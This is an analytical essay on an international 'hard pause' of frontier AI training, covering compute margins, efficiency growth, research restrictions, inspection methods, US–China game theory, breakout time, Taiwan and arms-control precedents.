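Researchers usually test an idea by training models with and without it and comparing the results, so a shortage of chips should slow them down by an amount that depends on the size of their experiments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an earlier study by Barnett, which found that researchers had developed around half of the innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or about 10²¹ operations. One eight-chip server running at a third of full speed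 could perform that many operations in four or five days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world.

Large experiments still matter because many ideas that work in small models do little for big ones. A violator who could not test at scale would have to risk a scarce training run on methods that might fail. If innovations that needed only small clusters accounted for half of past progress on a logarithmic scale, and a pause stopped all the others, a threefold yearly gain would fall to √3, or about 1.7-fold. A hundredfold margin would then last 8.4 years instead of 4.2. The study counted innovations but did not show that those needing only small clusters contributed half of the progress, so the true effect could be much larger or smaller.

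A hard pause might still leave chips available for large experiments. The existing training chips could keep running under inspection for years while factories built replacements. If inspectors allowed experiments smaller than a frontier training run, much research could continue legally, and a violator could read the published results. Governments that wanted a ten-year pause would have to decide how much of this research to permit.

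A pause would also cut off some of the help that trailing AI developers get from leading ones. Lifland and colleagues argue that a slowdown in the United States would slow China as well, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill from and worse algorithms to steal. A secret program during a global pause would lose the same help and have to make most of its own discoveries with a small staff. This is a good reason to expect efficiency to grow more slowly than it has in an open race.

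AI systems could have the opposite effect. Scher expects them to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any international agreement takes effect. Approved models would stay in use under a hard pause, so a secret program with few human researchers could use thousands of AI systems to do research. If a pause drove away nine-tenths of the people working on efficiency, AI systems that made each remaining researcher ten times as productive would make up for the loss.

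These systems would still need to test their ideas, and previous studies differ on how much a shortage of computing would limit them. If progress depends mostly on large experiments, a thousand of them sharing a small cluster would spend most of their time waiting for results. If they needed only a few well-chosen experiments, or could learn enough from small models, efficiency could grow faster during the pause than it did before. If it grew tenfold a year, a pause with a hundredfold margin would last two years. The ten-year estimate depends more on this question than on any remaining doubt about chip factories.

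### Restricting the research itself

Because methods can still improve under a ban on chips, some proposals would also restrict research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, combines both measures. It would ban some research and allow other research under monitoring. The ban would focus on work likely to advance frontier capabilities, and might also cover the design of better AI chips and methods of training across many small sites.

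Barnett thinks governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. A pause with a hundredfold margin would last four years if efficiency tripled annually, so his view seems too pessimistic for that case. But he is also concerned about legal training. Suppose an agreement allows runs of up to 10²⁴ operations. After five years of threefold annual growth in efficiency, a run of that size would achieve what had once taken 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations, about twice the trillion-weight example. The limit would have to fall every year, and it would restrict more and more ordinary research.

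Research is much harder to inspect than a factory because an idea may exist only in a notebook or a short file of code, whereas chips have serial numbers and use a lot of power. Scher catalogs 28 possible mechanisms, some not yet ready for use, and considers three kinds of violator: secret state programs, known companies, and academics or other small groups working on their own.

Checks would work best on known companies. Full-time auditors could work inside them, as resident inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Several employees from different divisions could periodically sign statements that no banned research was under way, so a company that wanted to cheat would need all of them to lie. An AI system could read the company's code and experiment logs and report only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would have to make sure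 the system had access to all the code and nobody could trick it. They could also test the company's new models for improvements that its declared methods didn't explain.

Most companies would comply without such intrusive checks. They generally obey the law, investors would withdraw, and researchers would be reluctant to risk prison for work they could not publish. Scher informally guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to 1 to 10 percent of its pre-agreement level.

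Suppose research effort drops to 10 percent of its former level and efficiency had been tripling each year. If progress on a logarithmic scale is proportional to effort, the yearly gain falls to about 1.12-fold, and a hundredfold margin lasts 42 years. Progress would probably fall less than effort, because researchers in a crowded field often duplicate each other's work. If it is proportional to the square root of effort, the yearly gain falls to 1.4-fold and the margin lasts 13 years. Either result would support the headline estimate, but the remaining 10 percent might include the most capable and best-funded state programs, which would matter out of proportion to their share of researchers.

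Inspectors could start looking for a secret program by interviewing AI researchers. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers relevant to frontier AI. Interviewing 30,000 of them twice a year would take 300 interviewers, each doing one interview a day for 200 days. Governments could also pay informants. The American securities regulator gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests asylum for informants and their families, which would matter most where reporting a state program is dangerous.

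The precedents for using these methods against a determined government are weak. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which cannot refuse, but no member has ever done so. Lie detectors are too unreliable to settle a case. A secret program that needed only one server for many of its experiments would leave far less physical evidence than a weapons plant. According to an article from the National University of Singapore (NUS), nuclear arms control succeeded by managing the deployment of weapons, without pausing physics research.

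Restrictions on research could still slow a secret program that inspectors failed to find. Researchers publish many of their methods, and a laboratory anywhere can adopt them within weeks. If inspectors reviewed papers before publication, the program would have to rediscover what others had found. It is also much easier to stop researchers from publishing ideas than to stop them from thinking of them. However, the program could still steal unpublished methods and use those already in print.

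Research by AI systems is in some ways easier to control than research by people. Operators could screen what users ask a model to do and refuse banned research, which raises fewer legal objections than reading a scientist's files. But copies of an open-weight model on private machines would escape such screening. Scher therefore includes in the catalog the more basic measure of preventing anyone from developing or spreading AI systems capable of such research. This works only if the pause begins before those systems are widely available.

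### What would happen when a pause ended?

Efficiency gains that help a violator during a pause become available to everyone when it ends. If efficiency grows 50% a year for ten years, a laboratory that resumes training on its old chips will have 58 times the effective compute it had when the pause began. AI researchers call such unused hardware or efficiency gains a compute overhang. An overhang could compress a decade of gradual improvement into a few months, leaving little time to study each new level of capability before the next arrives.

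The size of the overhang depends on the kind of pause. If governments banned only large training runs and let factories keep making training chips, both hardware and efficiency gains would accumulate. A hard pause would remove most of the hardware overhang. If governments had also destroyed the old training chips, laboratories would have to wait for new ones, though factories making inference-only chips could switch to training chips in about three months once they had suitable designs and masks. Efficiency gains would remain unless governments had slowed the research.

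*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines catch-up in a model of a laboratory that pauses while its supply of computing keeps growing. In its scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the accumulated risk during the pause, because even a model that nobody improves poses some danger, but reduces the risk afterward by 0.201. The risk added during the pause is higher when the pause starts later, since the laboratory then holds a more dangerous model. The two effects balance for a pause that begins after 12.8 months, and a later one increases the total risk. A pause in which nobody learns anything about safety is worse still, and without growth in computing it only prolongs exposure to the model.

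The early pause does well partly because the paper assumes that the danger from each advance is proportional to its speed. If danger rises faster than speed, the rapid catch-up after a pause could make things worse. The paper also notes a warning from the AI Futures Project, the group Lifland belongs to, that compute left unused under an international agreement could lead to very fast development once the agreement ended. The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists the overhang among the ways a pause could backfire.

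Governments could reduce this danger by ending the pause in stages. After ten years of 1.5-fold annual growth in training efficiency, a run of about 2 × 10²⁴ operations would match the trillion-weight model that once took 1.2 × 10²⁶. An authority could first allow runs of that size, test the results, and then raise the limit by a fixed factor about every six months. This would require the same inspectors and chip controls as the pause, so it would be possible only while the agreement still worked and would offer no protection if the pause collapsed.

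Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt progress and resume it later from a worse position. Leicht prefers to control the speed of development throughout, slowing it when institutions can't cope and speeding it up when they can. This objection is strong against a pause that simply expires, but weaker against one that ends in stages, because its last years would be a form of pacing.

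### When should training resume?

Most proposals set a condition for ending a pause rather than a date, which would be simple but has little connection to whether training has become safe. PauseAI (2024) wants no training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, a model from 2023, until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. Under the narrower test in *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal for AI companies, developers would pause when a model showed sufficiently dangerous capabilities and resume once they had reached agreed safety thresholds.

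The NUS article criticizes Anthropic's June proposal for describing a pause without exit criteria. It calls such a pause "merely a deferral" and asks what it would achieve if nobody had to solve the alignment problem, improve tools for understanding models or create international oversight before resuming. The same question applies to a hard pause, which would gain time without determining how anyone used it.

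Criteria for ending the pause are hard to write because nobody yet knows what adequate evidence of safety would look like. If the criteria are too vague, each government can claim that its own laboratories have met them. Demanding criteria might be impossible to meet during the pause, because some safety methods may need experiments on models more capable than the agreement allows. A joint laboratory could be allowed to train a few such models under guard, but that would weaken the ban, and the participants would have to trust each other not to take the results back to their own laboratories.

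Estimates of how much time safety work needs also differ. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a mutual pause that everyone keeps. The probability of global catastrophe is 6.7 percent with a 24-month pause and 2.3 percent with a 36-month pause, assuming that the period of rapid AI development would last 18 months at full speed. If that period would last 36 months, the probabilities are 26.1 and 10.3 percent. The exact percentages depend on assumed levels of danger and are not forecasts, but they illustrate why the necessary length of a pause depends on more than when safety research is expected to succeed.

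Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, and doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. If Lifland is right, a four-year pause might end too early to be worth much on its own. If researchers could solve alignment in two years, the dispute over whether a pause could last ten would be largely irrelevant.

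### Could a pause become permanent?

Some people worry more that a pause would never end than that it would fail. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an indefinite pause is somewhat plausible and would be much worse than a brief one. It divides past moratoriums on technology into those that governments or scientists soon lifted and those that became indefinite bans. The short ones include the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, and the 2014 moratorium on research that makes viruses more dangerous.

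Biologists ended most of the DNA moratorium within a year, after agreeing on safety rules at a conference. They could do this because their fear was specific, experiments could test it, and laboratories were ready to resume work. In 1982, countries voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling, which they planned to review by 1990. It is still in force, although a few countries hunt whales outside it.

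A hard pause could outlast its purpose. Companies that had invested in inference-only chips would lose money if new models made their products obsolete. An inspectorate with thousands of employees would have reasons to recommend that it continue. If lifting the pause required both the United States and China to agree, either could keep it in place by refusing. An agreement that expired unless governments renewed it would reduce this risk, but every party would know the expiry date and could prepare for it, perhaps by designing training chips in advance.

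Under the duration formula, any starting margin eventually runs out if efficiency keeps growing and a violator keeps its hardware. A pause could last indefinitely only if the violator's hardware shrank at least as fast as its methods improved. If chips failed at 8 percent a year, efficiency would have to grow by less than 9 percent a year. Governments could not achieve that without suppressing nearly all relevant research for generations. One danger of keeping a pause in force too long is therefore that it could stop working before anyone admits it, and a violator could bring about what it was meant to prevent while law-abiding laboratories were still waiting for permission.

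### Does the chance to begin a pause shrink with time?

Barnett argues that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use it. He lists 15 ways this could happen and classifies five as almost impossible to reverse. Two of these are the publication of a more efficient training method and of a new paradigm that needs far less computing, since people can't unlearn either once it is published. The other three are training a catastrophically dangerous model, releasing such a model, and releasing models that act autonomously.

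Most of the other changes are hard but possible to undo. Chips spread to more owners and countries, companies and the public come to depend on AI, and international relations change. Some of these changes reinforce each other. Better training methods make every untracked chip more useful, and a government that expects a ban has a reason to hide chips before it takes effect. A long debate about whether to pause can therefore make a pause harder if there are no controls on hardware in the meantime.

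Delaying a pause can shorten it by more than the length of the delay, because methods improve faster before a pause than during one. A pause that began today with a hundredfold margin and slowed efficiency growth from threefold to 1.5-fold a year would last 11.4 years. If governments waited two years while efficiency tripled annually, the margin would fall to 11-fold and the pause would last 5.9 years. If the violator's hidden hardware also doubled in each of those years, the margin would be less than threefold and the pause would last 2.5 years.

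| Start of the pause | Duration if hidden hardware is constant before the pause | Duration if hidden hardware doubles yearly before the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 11.4 years | 11.4 years |
| In one year | 8.6 years | 6.9 years |
| In two years | 5.9 years | 2.5 years |

This calculation assumes that governments would cap capability at the same level whenever the pause began. They could instead let laboratories continue for two years and then set a higher cap, which a violator would need more computing to exceed. This would restore the lost duration, but the world would have more capable models during the pause, perhaps including some that could do AI research on their own. The trade-off would be worthwhile if those models turned out to be safe and useful, but not if they were already dangerous.

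Waiting also has advantages, because governments would learn more about how dangerous the models are and engineers would have time to develop inference-only chips and better monitoring. Barnett answers that governments can prepare for a pause at relatively small cost without committing to one. Registering chips and tracking new production now would preserve the option of pausing later. He recommends acting conservatively because there may be no way to tell whether the point of no return is approaching or has already passed.

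## Would the United States and China both keep to it?

Even after preparing for a pause, the United States and China would still have to agree to stop training frontier models and then keep the agreement for years. Eichengreen and colleagues acknowledge the common view that the two countries would not do this because each is too afraid of being left behind.

The case for that view is strong. Whoever first builds AI far beyond today's could gain a lasting military and economic advantage. If China keeps its promise, the United States can win that advantage by training in secret, and if China is training in secret, the United States loses by keeping its own promise. Either way the United States does better by training, and Beijing can reason in the same way. This is true even if both governments only want to be safe, because neither can rule out that the other is cheating, and each knows that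 the other has the same doubt.

This problem is worse with AI than with missiles. A country needs years to build enough missiles to change the military balance, and satellites can photograph many of them. But a better training method fits in a small file, and because AI models help develop their successors, a small lead may grow. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who controls the pace of frontier AI, notes that even Amodei, who wants to slow down, thinks the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how much democracies can do so.

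### What the supply chain can answer

The op-ed's premises are that training depends on chips, that few firms can make them, and that inference-only chips can replace them. Each premise weakens the objection about rivalry between the United States and China only to the extent that it makes cheating less attractive.

Training depends on chips, so governments can verify a promise not to train by inspecting hardware. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues that a pause fails because governments cannot verify frontier capability, and that nobody can take back knowledge once it has spread. The point about verification is a good objection to an agreement that limits model capability. It has less force against a hard pause, since inspectors would count chips and would not need to measure capability. But a hard pause could not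 stop knowledge from spreading.

Because so few firms can make the chips, a government that left the pause could not quickly buy more. This reduces the temptation to leave, but more for China than for the United States, because most of the firms are in the United States or in places that depend on it for their defense. If the United States broke the agreement, Nvidia's suppliers could be making training chips again within months, in far larger numbers than Huawei could. China can therefore take less reassurance from the small number of chipmakers than the United States can.

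Inference-only chips would make a pause less painful, so governments would have less reason to leave it.

These premises help explain how a pause could hold once governments had agreed to it. They don't give either government a reason to sign.

### From a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game

Suppose that a government values a successful secret advance at 10, a continuing pause at 6 and an open race at 2. It gets 0 if it keeps the pause while its rival's secret advance succeeds. If nobody can detect cheating, its payoffs are:

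| | Rival pauses | Rival trains |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 6 | 0 |
| It trains | 10 | 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country scores higher by training, whether the other trains or pauses, so both train and score 2 each instead of the 6 they would each get if both paused.

In an assurance game, each side prefers to pause if the other does, and trains only if it expects the other to train. Game theorists often illustrate it with two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Both prefer the stag, but a hunter who expects the other to leave will go after a hare instead. The obstacle to a pause in such a game is mistrust, since neither side gains by training while the other pauses.

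Inspections can turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Let W be the value of cheating successfully, P the value of a continuing pause, R the value of a renewed race, and d the probability that the other side detects the cheating before it succeeds. A government that cheats gets W if nobody catches it in time and R if somebody does, so cheating pays only if:

(1 − d)W + dR > P

The pause therefore holds when d is greater than (W − P) ÷ (W − R). With the numbers above, that is 4 ÷ 8, or one half. If inspectors have a 75 percent chance of catching a violation in time, the payoffs become:

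| | Rival pauses | Rival trains |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 6 | 1.5 |
| It trains | 4 | 2 |

If a government trusts its rival to pause, it now gets 6 by pausing and only 4 by cheating. But if it expects its rival to train, it still does slightly better by training too, so a race remains possible even with good inspections. *Agreements Have a Clock* finds the same in a more detailed model, where both countries racing is always an equilibrium.

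The required chance of detection depends heavily on what governments believe about AI:

| Belief | W | P | R | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10 | 6 | 2 | 50% |
| Winning is worth twice as much | 20 | 6 | 2 | 78% |
| Pausing is expensive | 10 | 3 | 2 | 88% |
| A race would probably end in catastrophe | 10 | 6 | −10 | 20% |
| Even the winner would probably lose control of the AI | 5 | 6 | 2 | None |

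A government has no reason to cheat on a pause if it thinks nobody could control the AI it would get by cheating. But if it thinks the danger isn't real and that winning the race would bring a huge advantage, it might cheat even under good inspections. Evidence about the risks could therefore help sustain a pause as much as better monitoring would, provided that both governments believed it.

### Deterring a violation and stopping one

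*Agreements Have a Clock* derives its payoffs from assumptions about what governments want. Each country values survival at 1 and control over the future at 4, and expects half of that control in a race. The probability of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither country advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. After subtracting costs, a pause is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful breakout 3.2 and a race 1.0. By the formula above, a 32 percent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating.

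That is encouragingly low, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Under the paper's formulas, cutting that success rate to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring and cost about three and a half times what either country in the example would be willing to pay. A government confident that it understood its rival's motives might accept the cheaper system, but a defense ministry that had to plan for misjudging them probably wouldn't.

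The paper's two values are illustrative, and the result depends on them. If survival were worth 4 and control 1, pausing together would be worth 3.85 and a successful breakout 3.2. Neither country would cheat, and each would keep pausing while its rival raced. A country with those values would be easy to exploit if its rival had the paper's values.

Deterrence also requires each side to believe that the other would respond to cheating. In the model, the response is to restart the race. Restarting recovers a share of control worth 1.2, which exceeds the 0.8 lost to spending and added danger, so the threat is credible. If the probability of catastrophe in a race were 60 percent instead of 40, restarting would recover only 0.8 and lose 1.0. A cheater could then expect its rival to protest but not restart the race. Fear of AI can therefore weaken the threat that deters cheating, even though it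 makes governments more willing to pause.

Inspections have a political drawback that this calculation leaves out. The paper cites research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector who checks a data center for secret training may learn how that country's military uses AI. Factory inspections would reveal less about military use than inspections of existing chips.

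### How much warning would a government have?

Detecting a violation is useful only if it leaves time to respond. A 1989 American assessment of how to verify a nuclear treaty, cited in *Agreements Have a Clock*, treated collecting information, judging whether a violation mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time as separate tasks. Arms controllers use the term "breakout time" for how long a violator needs, which for a nuclear program usually means the time to produce enough material for one bomb. Under an AI pause, breakout time would be the time a party needs to gain a decisive advance after abandoning or cheating on the agreement.

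The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed for a breakout time of at least one year. Turning natural uranium into enough material for a bomb takes about 5,000 units of enrichment work, and Iran's basic centrifuges each did roughly one unit a year. The agreement let Iran enrich with about 5,000 of them:

5,000 units ÷ (5,000 centrifuges × 1 unit a year) = 1 year

It also limited Iran's stock of partly enriched uranium, because much of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade has already been done in that material. Before the agreement, American officials had estimated the breakout time at two to three months.

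*AI Breakout Time* applies this principle to AI. Governments would choose a permitted level of capability from which a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to reach dangerous AI. An estimate of three years leaves room for error, since the true figure might be one year. The author thought in September 2026 that full self-improvement by AI was one or two years away, so stopping at the existing frontier would not give enough warning. The post therefore suggests destroying the weights of at least GPT-6 and the latest Claude models. Governments could also lengthen the breakout time by allowing fewer chips. If someone leaked a much more efficient training method, governments would lower the permitted level again.

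This is a better target than a fixed limit on capability, but it requires more of the parties. Two governments that struggle to agree on stopping would have to agree to return to lower capability levels, perhaps several times. They also couldn't recall open-weight models, which are six to eight months behind the leading closed ones, according to the post.

As the post acknowledges, limits on uranium are easier to plan than limits on AI. Iran had no bomb in 2015, whereas laboratories already have millions of AI chips and powerful models. A better model can also speed up work on the next one, while enriched uranium doesn't help anyone enrich more.

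The example in the previous section assumed that a dangerous model would take 1.2 × 10²⁸ operations with the methods known at the start of a pause, and that one H100-class chip could perform 10²² a year. The breakout time for a government that openly expelled the inspectors would then be:

years = 1.2 × 10²⁸ ÷ (number of chips × 10²²)

If the 1.12 million chips that Epoch AI attributes to China were all this fast, China would need about 13 months for the run. If the United States had ten million, which is plausible given how many of the world's chips American companies own, it would need about six weeks. Both would also need time to reconnect the chips and organize the run. Because China would take longer, it would have more reason than the United States to fear a sudden withdrawal.

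To keep each country a year away from the dangerous model, a pause would have to limit each to 1.2 million working training chips. If training efficiency grew 50% a year, the limit would fall to about 21,000 chips after ten years. Preserving that year of warning for a decade would therefore require the United States to destroy or disable most of its training chips at the start, and both countries to give up nearly all the rest later.

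This would slow down both a violator and a government that wanted to respond by training again. *Agreements Have a Clock* gives an example in which computing hardware keeps growing and the trailing country needs 8.6 months to catch up with the frozen frontier after a year of pause. If restarting took the leader three months, inspectors would have 5.6 months to find the violation, less than the 6.9 months needed to sustain cooperation. Under a hard pause, governments could respond faster if both kept a few training chips under joint seal, but the reserve would also help whoever broke the seal first.

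### What the governments have said

China's first reactions to the American debate about slowing down were hostile, partly because of the terms on offer. In his essay of 12 September, Amodei proposed that the United States and its allies slow down only after extending their lead over China. He wanted to ban sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to stop smuggling, remote access to foreign data centers and distillation. He expected these measures to widen the American lead considerably within three to five years. He also favored talks with China on AI safety.

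Liu Liu (2026), in *Lianhe Zaobao*, reported the Chinese responses. On 13 September the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the talk of slowing down a Cold War script and objected that the essay included many provisions to contain China. Two days later it attributed Amodei's position to a commercial interest in preserving a monopoly. The Foreign Ministry was more restrained, saying on 14 September that spreading threat narratives served nobody's interests. The next day it called for a global framework, arguing that a few countries or companies could not produce an effective solution alone.

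These statements reject an American-led slowdown aimed at China, but we can't infer from them how Beijing would answer an offer to stop production in both countries on the same day. Zhu Feida of Singapore Management University told Liu that China takes the safety of AI models seriously but objects when others treat its AI development as a threat. That would leave room for an agreement about a shared danger, though letting foreign inspectors into SMIC would be a much bigger step than discussing safety.

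President Donald Trump's views were harder to reconcile with a pause. He dismissed the threat from AI to humanity as a hoax and warned that the United States could lose its lead if there were a slowdown. In the terms of the game, he saw a large prize for winning and little danger in the race, the combination that makes cheating most attractive.

In June 2026, however, his Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs. Public opinion also leaves room for a change of policy. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October AP-NORC poll in which 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and only 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. But people who think AI is developing too fast may still oppose a pause that they expect to benefit China.

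*We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out Andy Burnham's plan to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. China and the United States both belong to the G20, so the plan fits Beijing's demand for a broad framework better than an agreement among American companies would. But the compact would not stop anyone from training a model. The G20 also decides by consensus and has no inspectors, and Taiwan is not a member.

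According to Yang (2026), in *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停*, Amodei wrote on 6 December that the verifiable global pause he would support was extremely unlikely, and even less likely to last, but that governments should still try for one. He considered a global slowdown more realistic. His doubt that a pause would last contradicts the October report, which found one sustainable.

### Could Beijing accept an American lead?

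In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not agree to any pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They conclude that, to get a mutual deal, the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade.

The terms matter because China could see the proposed slowdown as a trap. In a Chinese commentary from September, republished by Huxiu, Li Yuhua (2026) compared it to the Hongmen banquet, a feast in 206 BC at which the hosts planned to kill their guest. Li argued that if China accepted, American standards for testing models and monitoring computing could become the international rules and limit China's ability to catch up. If China declined, the United States could accuse it of rejecting responsibility for global safety.

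A hard pause would treat the two countries more equally than Amodei's September terms, because Nvidia would have to stop making training chips too. It would still leave American companies with more chips and better models. China would have reason to prefer a pause to a race if it expected to fall further behind, since a pause would freeze the gap. But if it expected its own chip industry to mature in the early 2030s, it would be giving up its best chance to overtake the United States.

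China has accepted a comparable disadvantage before. When it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, it had carried out 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than a thousand, so a ban preserved the American advantage in test data. But China finished a last series of tests before signing and already had weapons that could deter an attack. It might similarly accept a pause in AI training once its models were capable enough for it to feel safe, even if American models remained better.

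Negotiators could narrow the gap between the two countries by letting Chinese laboratories catch up to the leading American models before the freeze, letting both countries run the same approved models, or giving each country the same number of training chips. Giving China more chips would make the agreement harder to police. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower six months behind catches up with a halted leader in 12 months, but in 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader. Deterring it then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Destroying American chips until both countries had the same number would avoid this problem, but the United States would have to give up an expensive advantage.

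The United States could also move first. Lifland wants it to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. This makes sense in an assurance game, because giving something up first is better evidence of good intentions than a promise.

*Agreements Have a Clock* suggests that a short pause by the United States alone would be less risky than it sounds. The follower in its example starts only six months behind but takes a year to catch up, because 81 percent of its initial progress came from knowledge spreading from the leader, and there is less to learn as the gap closes. A 12-month pause by the leader alone reduces the probability of global catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent, while a pause by both reduces it to 27 percent. If the leader paused alone for longer, it would lose its lead. These figures are assumptions too, so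 an American president would be relying on a guess about how much Chinese laboratories depend on American ones.

### The problem of Taiwan

A hard pause needs inspectors at TSMC's factories in Taiwan. Beijing claims Taiwan as part of China and would object to a treaty that Taiwan signed as a state. Taipei would be reluctant to admit inspectors from a government that has threatened to take the island by force.

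Nuclear inspections offer a partial solution. The International Atomic Energy Agency has recognized the government in Beijing since 1971, yet it still inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites under arrangements that involve the United States. In 1988, American pressure ended Taiwan's secret work on nuclear weapons. Inspectors from neutral countries could check TSMC in a similar way. China would then have to rely on other people's reports about the most important factory, though its own inspectors could probably visit American data centers.

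A blockade or invasion of Taiwan would endanger the pause even if neither side had cheated. If TSMC stopped working, China's own fabs would become the main source of advanced logic chips. If China captured TSMC's fabs intact, it could try to run them, but without replacement parts from ASML. A pause might make an attack slightly less attractive, since TSMC would no longer be making training chips for American laboratories. But some people in Taiwan see the world's dependence on TSMC as protection, and they would want to know that orders for inference-only chips would keep the company indispensable.

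### What could other countries do?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows what countries can do outside an agreement. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

A hard pause would make it much harder for a country that stayed out to continue frontier training on its own. Many countries have uranium, but hardly any can make advanced chips, so a halt in production would also restrict governments that had never agreed to it. They would have only the chips they already owned or could smuggle in. With 100,000 H100-class chips, training the dangerous model in the example would take 12 years using the methods known at the start. If training efficiency grew 50% a year, a government could wait almost four years before starting and finish in about six and a half years in total. A ten-year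 pause would therefore need a way to deal with any country that held that many chips.

A small country could be more dangerous hosting other people's AI work than competing with its own. It could rent old chips to foreign customers, or welcome researchers leaving countries where their work was illegal. A great power could also pay it to house a secret program, then deny involvement if inspectors found the program. To prevent this, the rules would have to cover what a participating country's companies and officials did abroad as well as at home.

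The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan would have considerable bargaining power because their companies supply machines, memory and materials that chipmakers need. If the Netherlands let ASML sell freely, or South Korea refused to restrict its memory makers, a determined buyer could get around the halt. The United States and China therefore could not simply present these countries with a finished agreement.

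### Punishing a government that cheats

The United Nations could not punish the United States or China, since each has a veto in the Security Council. It could impose sanctions on a smaller country, but only if both agreed.

The participants could punish a smaller country by refusing to sell it inference-only chips and spare parts. *AI Breakout Time* would also permit military action against the data centers of particularly harmful violators. Such attacks have a mixed record. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its secret nuclear weapons work, which ended only with the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed. Neither the United States nor China could rely on threatening the other with such an attack, because it could lead to nuclear war.

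Economic penalties are more believable. If a cheater that got caught suffered a loss F on top of the renewed race, the pause would hold when d was greater than:

(W − P) ÷ (W − R + F)

In the starting example, a penalty of 4 would reduce the required chance of detection from 50 to 33 percent. The throttling that Goldstein and Salib propose could be used as a penalty, as well as to bring China into negotiations. But China can restrict trade too. In 2025 it limited exports of rare-earth metals that American manufacturers need, and the two governments then agreed to a truce. Each government would therefore have to consider how imposing a penalty could hurt its own country.

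Small penalties would be as important as large ones. If the only penalty for a violation were ending the pause, governments would be tempted to overlook a few hundred missing chips or a locked room. A violator could then test how much the others would tolerate. Participants could agree in advance on escalating penalties, such as extra inspections, then tariffs and the temporary closure of a data center.

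### What happened to earlier agreements?

Rivals have checked each other before. *Who Can Say No?* mentions that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to open missile sites to each other's inspectors. That agreement, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, was among the more successful ones:

| Agreement | What it restricted | How the parties checked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
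| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Battleships, with a ten-year break in construction | Mostly open observation, since shipyards are hard to hide | Japan left at the end of 1936 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | No inspections | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its program |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers | Inspectors at bases and factories until 2001 | The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles; the United States left in 2019 |
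| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | Nuclear explosions | Earthquake sensors and other instruments | It never took legal effect, but neither the United States nor China announced a test in the next 29 years |
| Iran agreement, 2015 | Uranium enrichment | Frequent inspections and cameras | The United States left in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019 |

The Biological Weapons Convention is the clearest warning against relying on promises. The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons program that employed tens of thousands of people while it was a party to the treaty, and Russia admitted this only in 1992. Western governments had suspicions, especially after anthrax leaked from a military site in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, but they learned the program's scale only when a senior scientist defected ten years later. That scale stayed secret for over a decade, which is a reason to be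 less confident that whistleblowers would quickly expose a hidden AI program.

The INF Treaty worked better while inspectors were present. Inspections ended in 2001 as planned, and the United States later concluded that Russia had begun developing a banned missile within the following decade. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 but did not withdraw until 2019. Russia denied the violation throughout. A hard pause would need inspections for as long as it lasted and a faster way to settle disputes.

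Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits of the nuclear deal until after the United States had left it. The United States left because a new president judged the deal a bad one. A ten-year pause would span at least two American presidential elections, but the game theory above treats each country as if it had a single set of preferences for the whole period. Ratification by the Senate would help, although presidents have withdrawn from ratified treaties too.

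The Washington Naval Treaty is perhaps the closest precedent for a hard pause, because it stopped the construction of expensive machines that few countries could build. It also preserved the American and British lead by allowing Japan three tons of battleships for every five that either country could have. Japan accepted this partly because both countries promised not to fortify most of their bases in the western Pacific, which made the smaller fleet adequate for its defense. The three navies then competed in cruisers, whose total tonnage the treaty did not limit.

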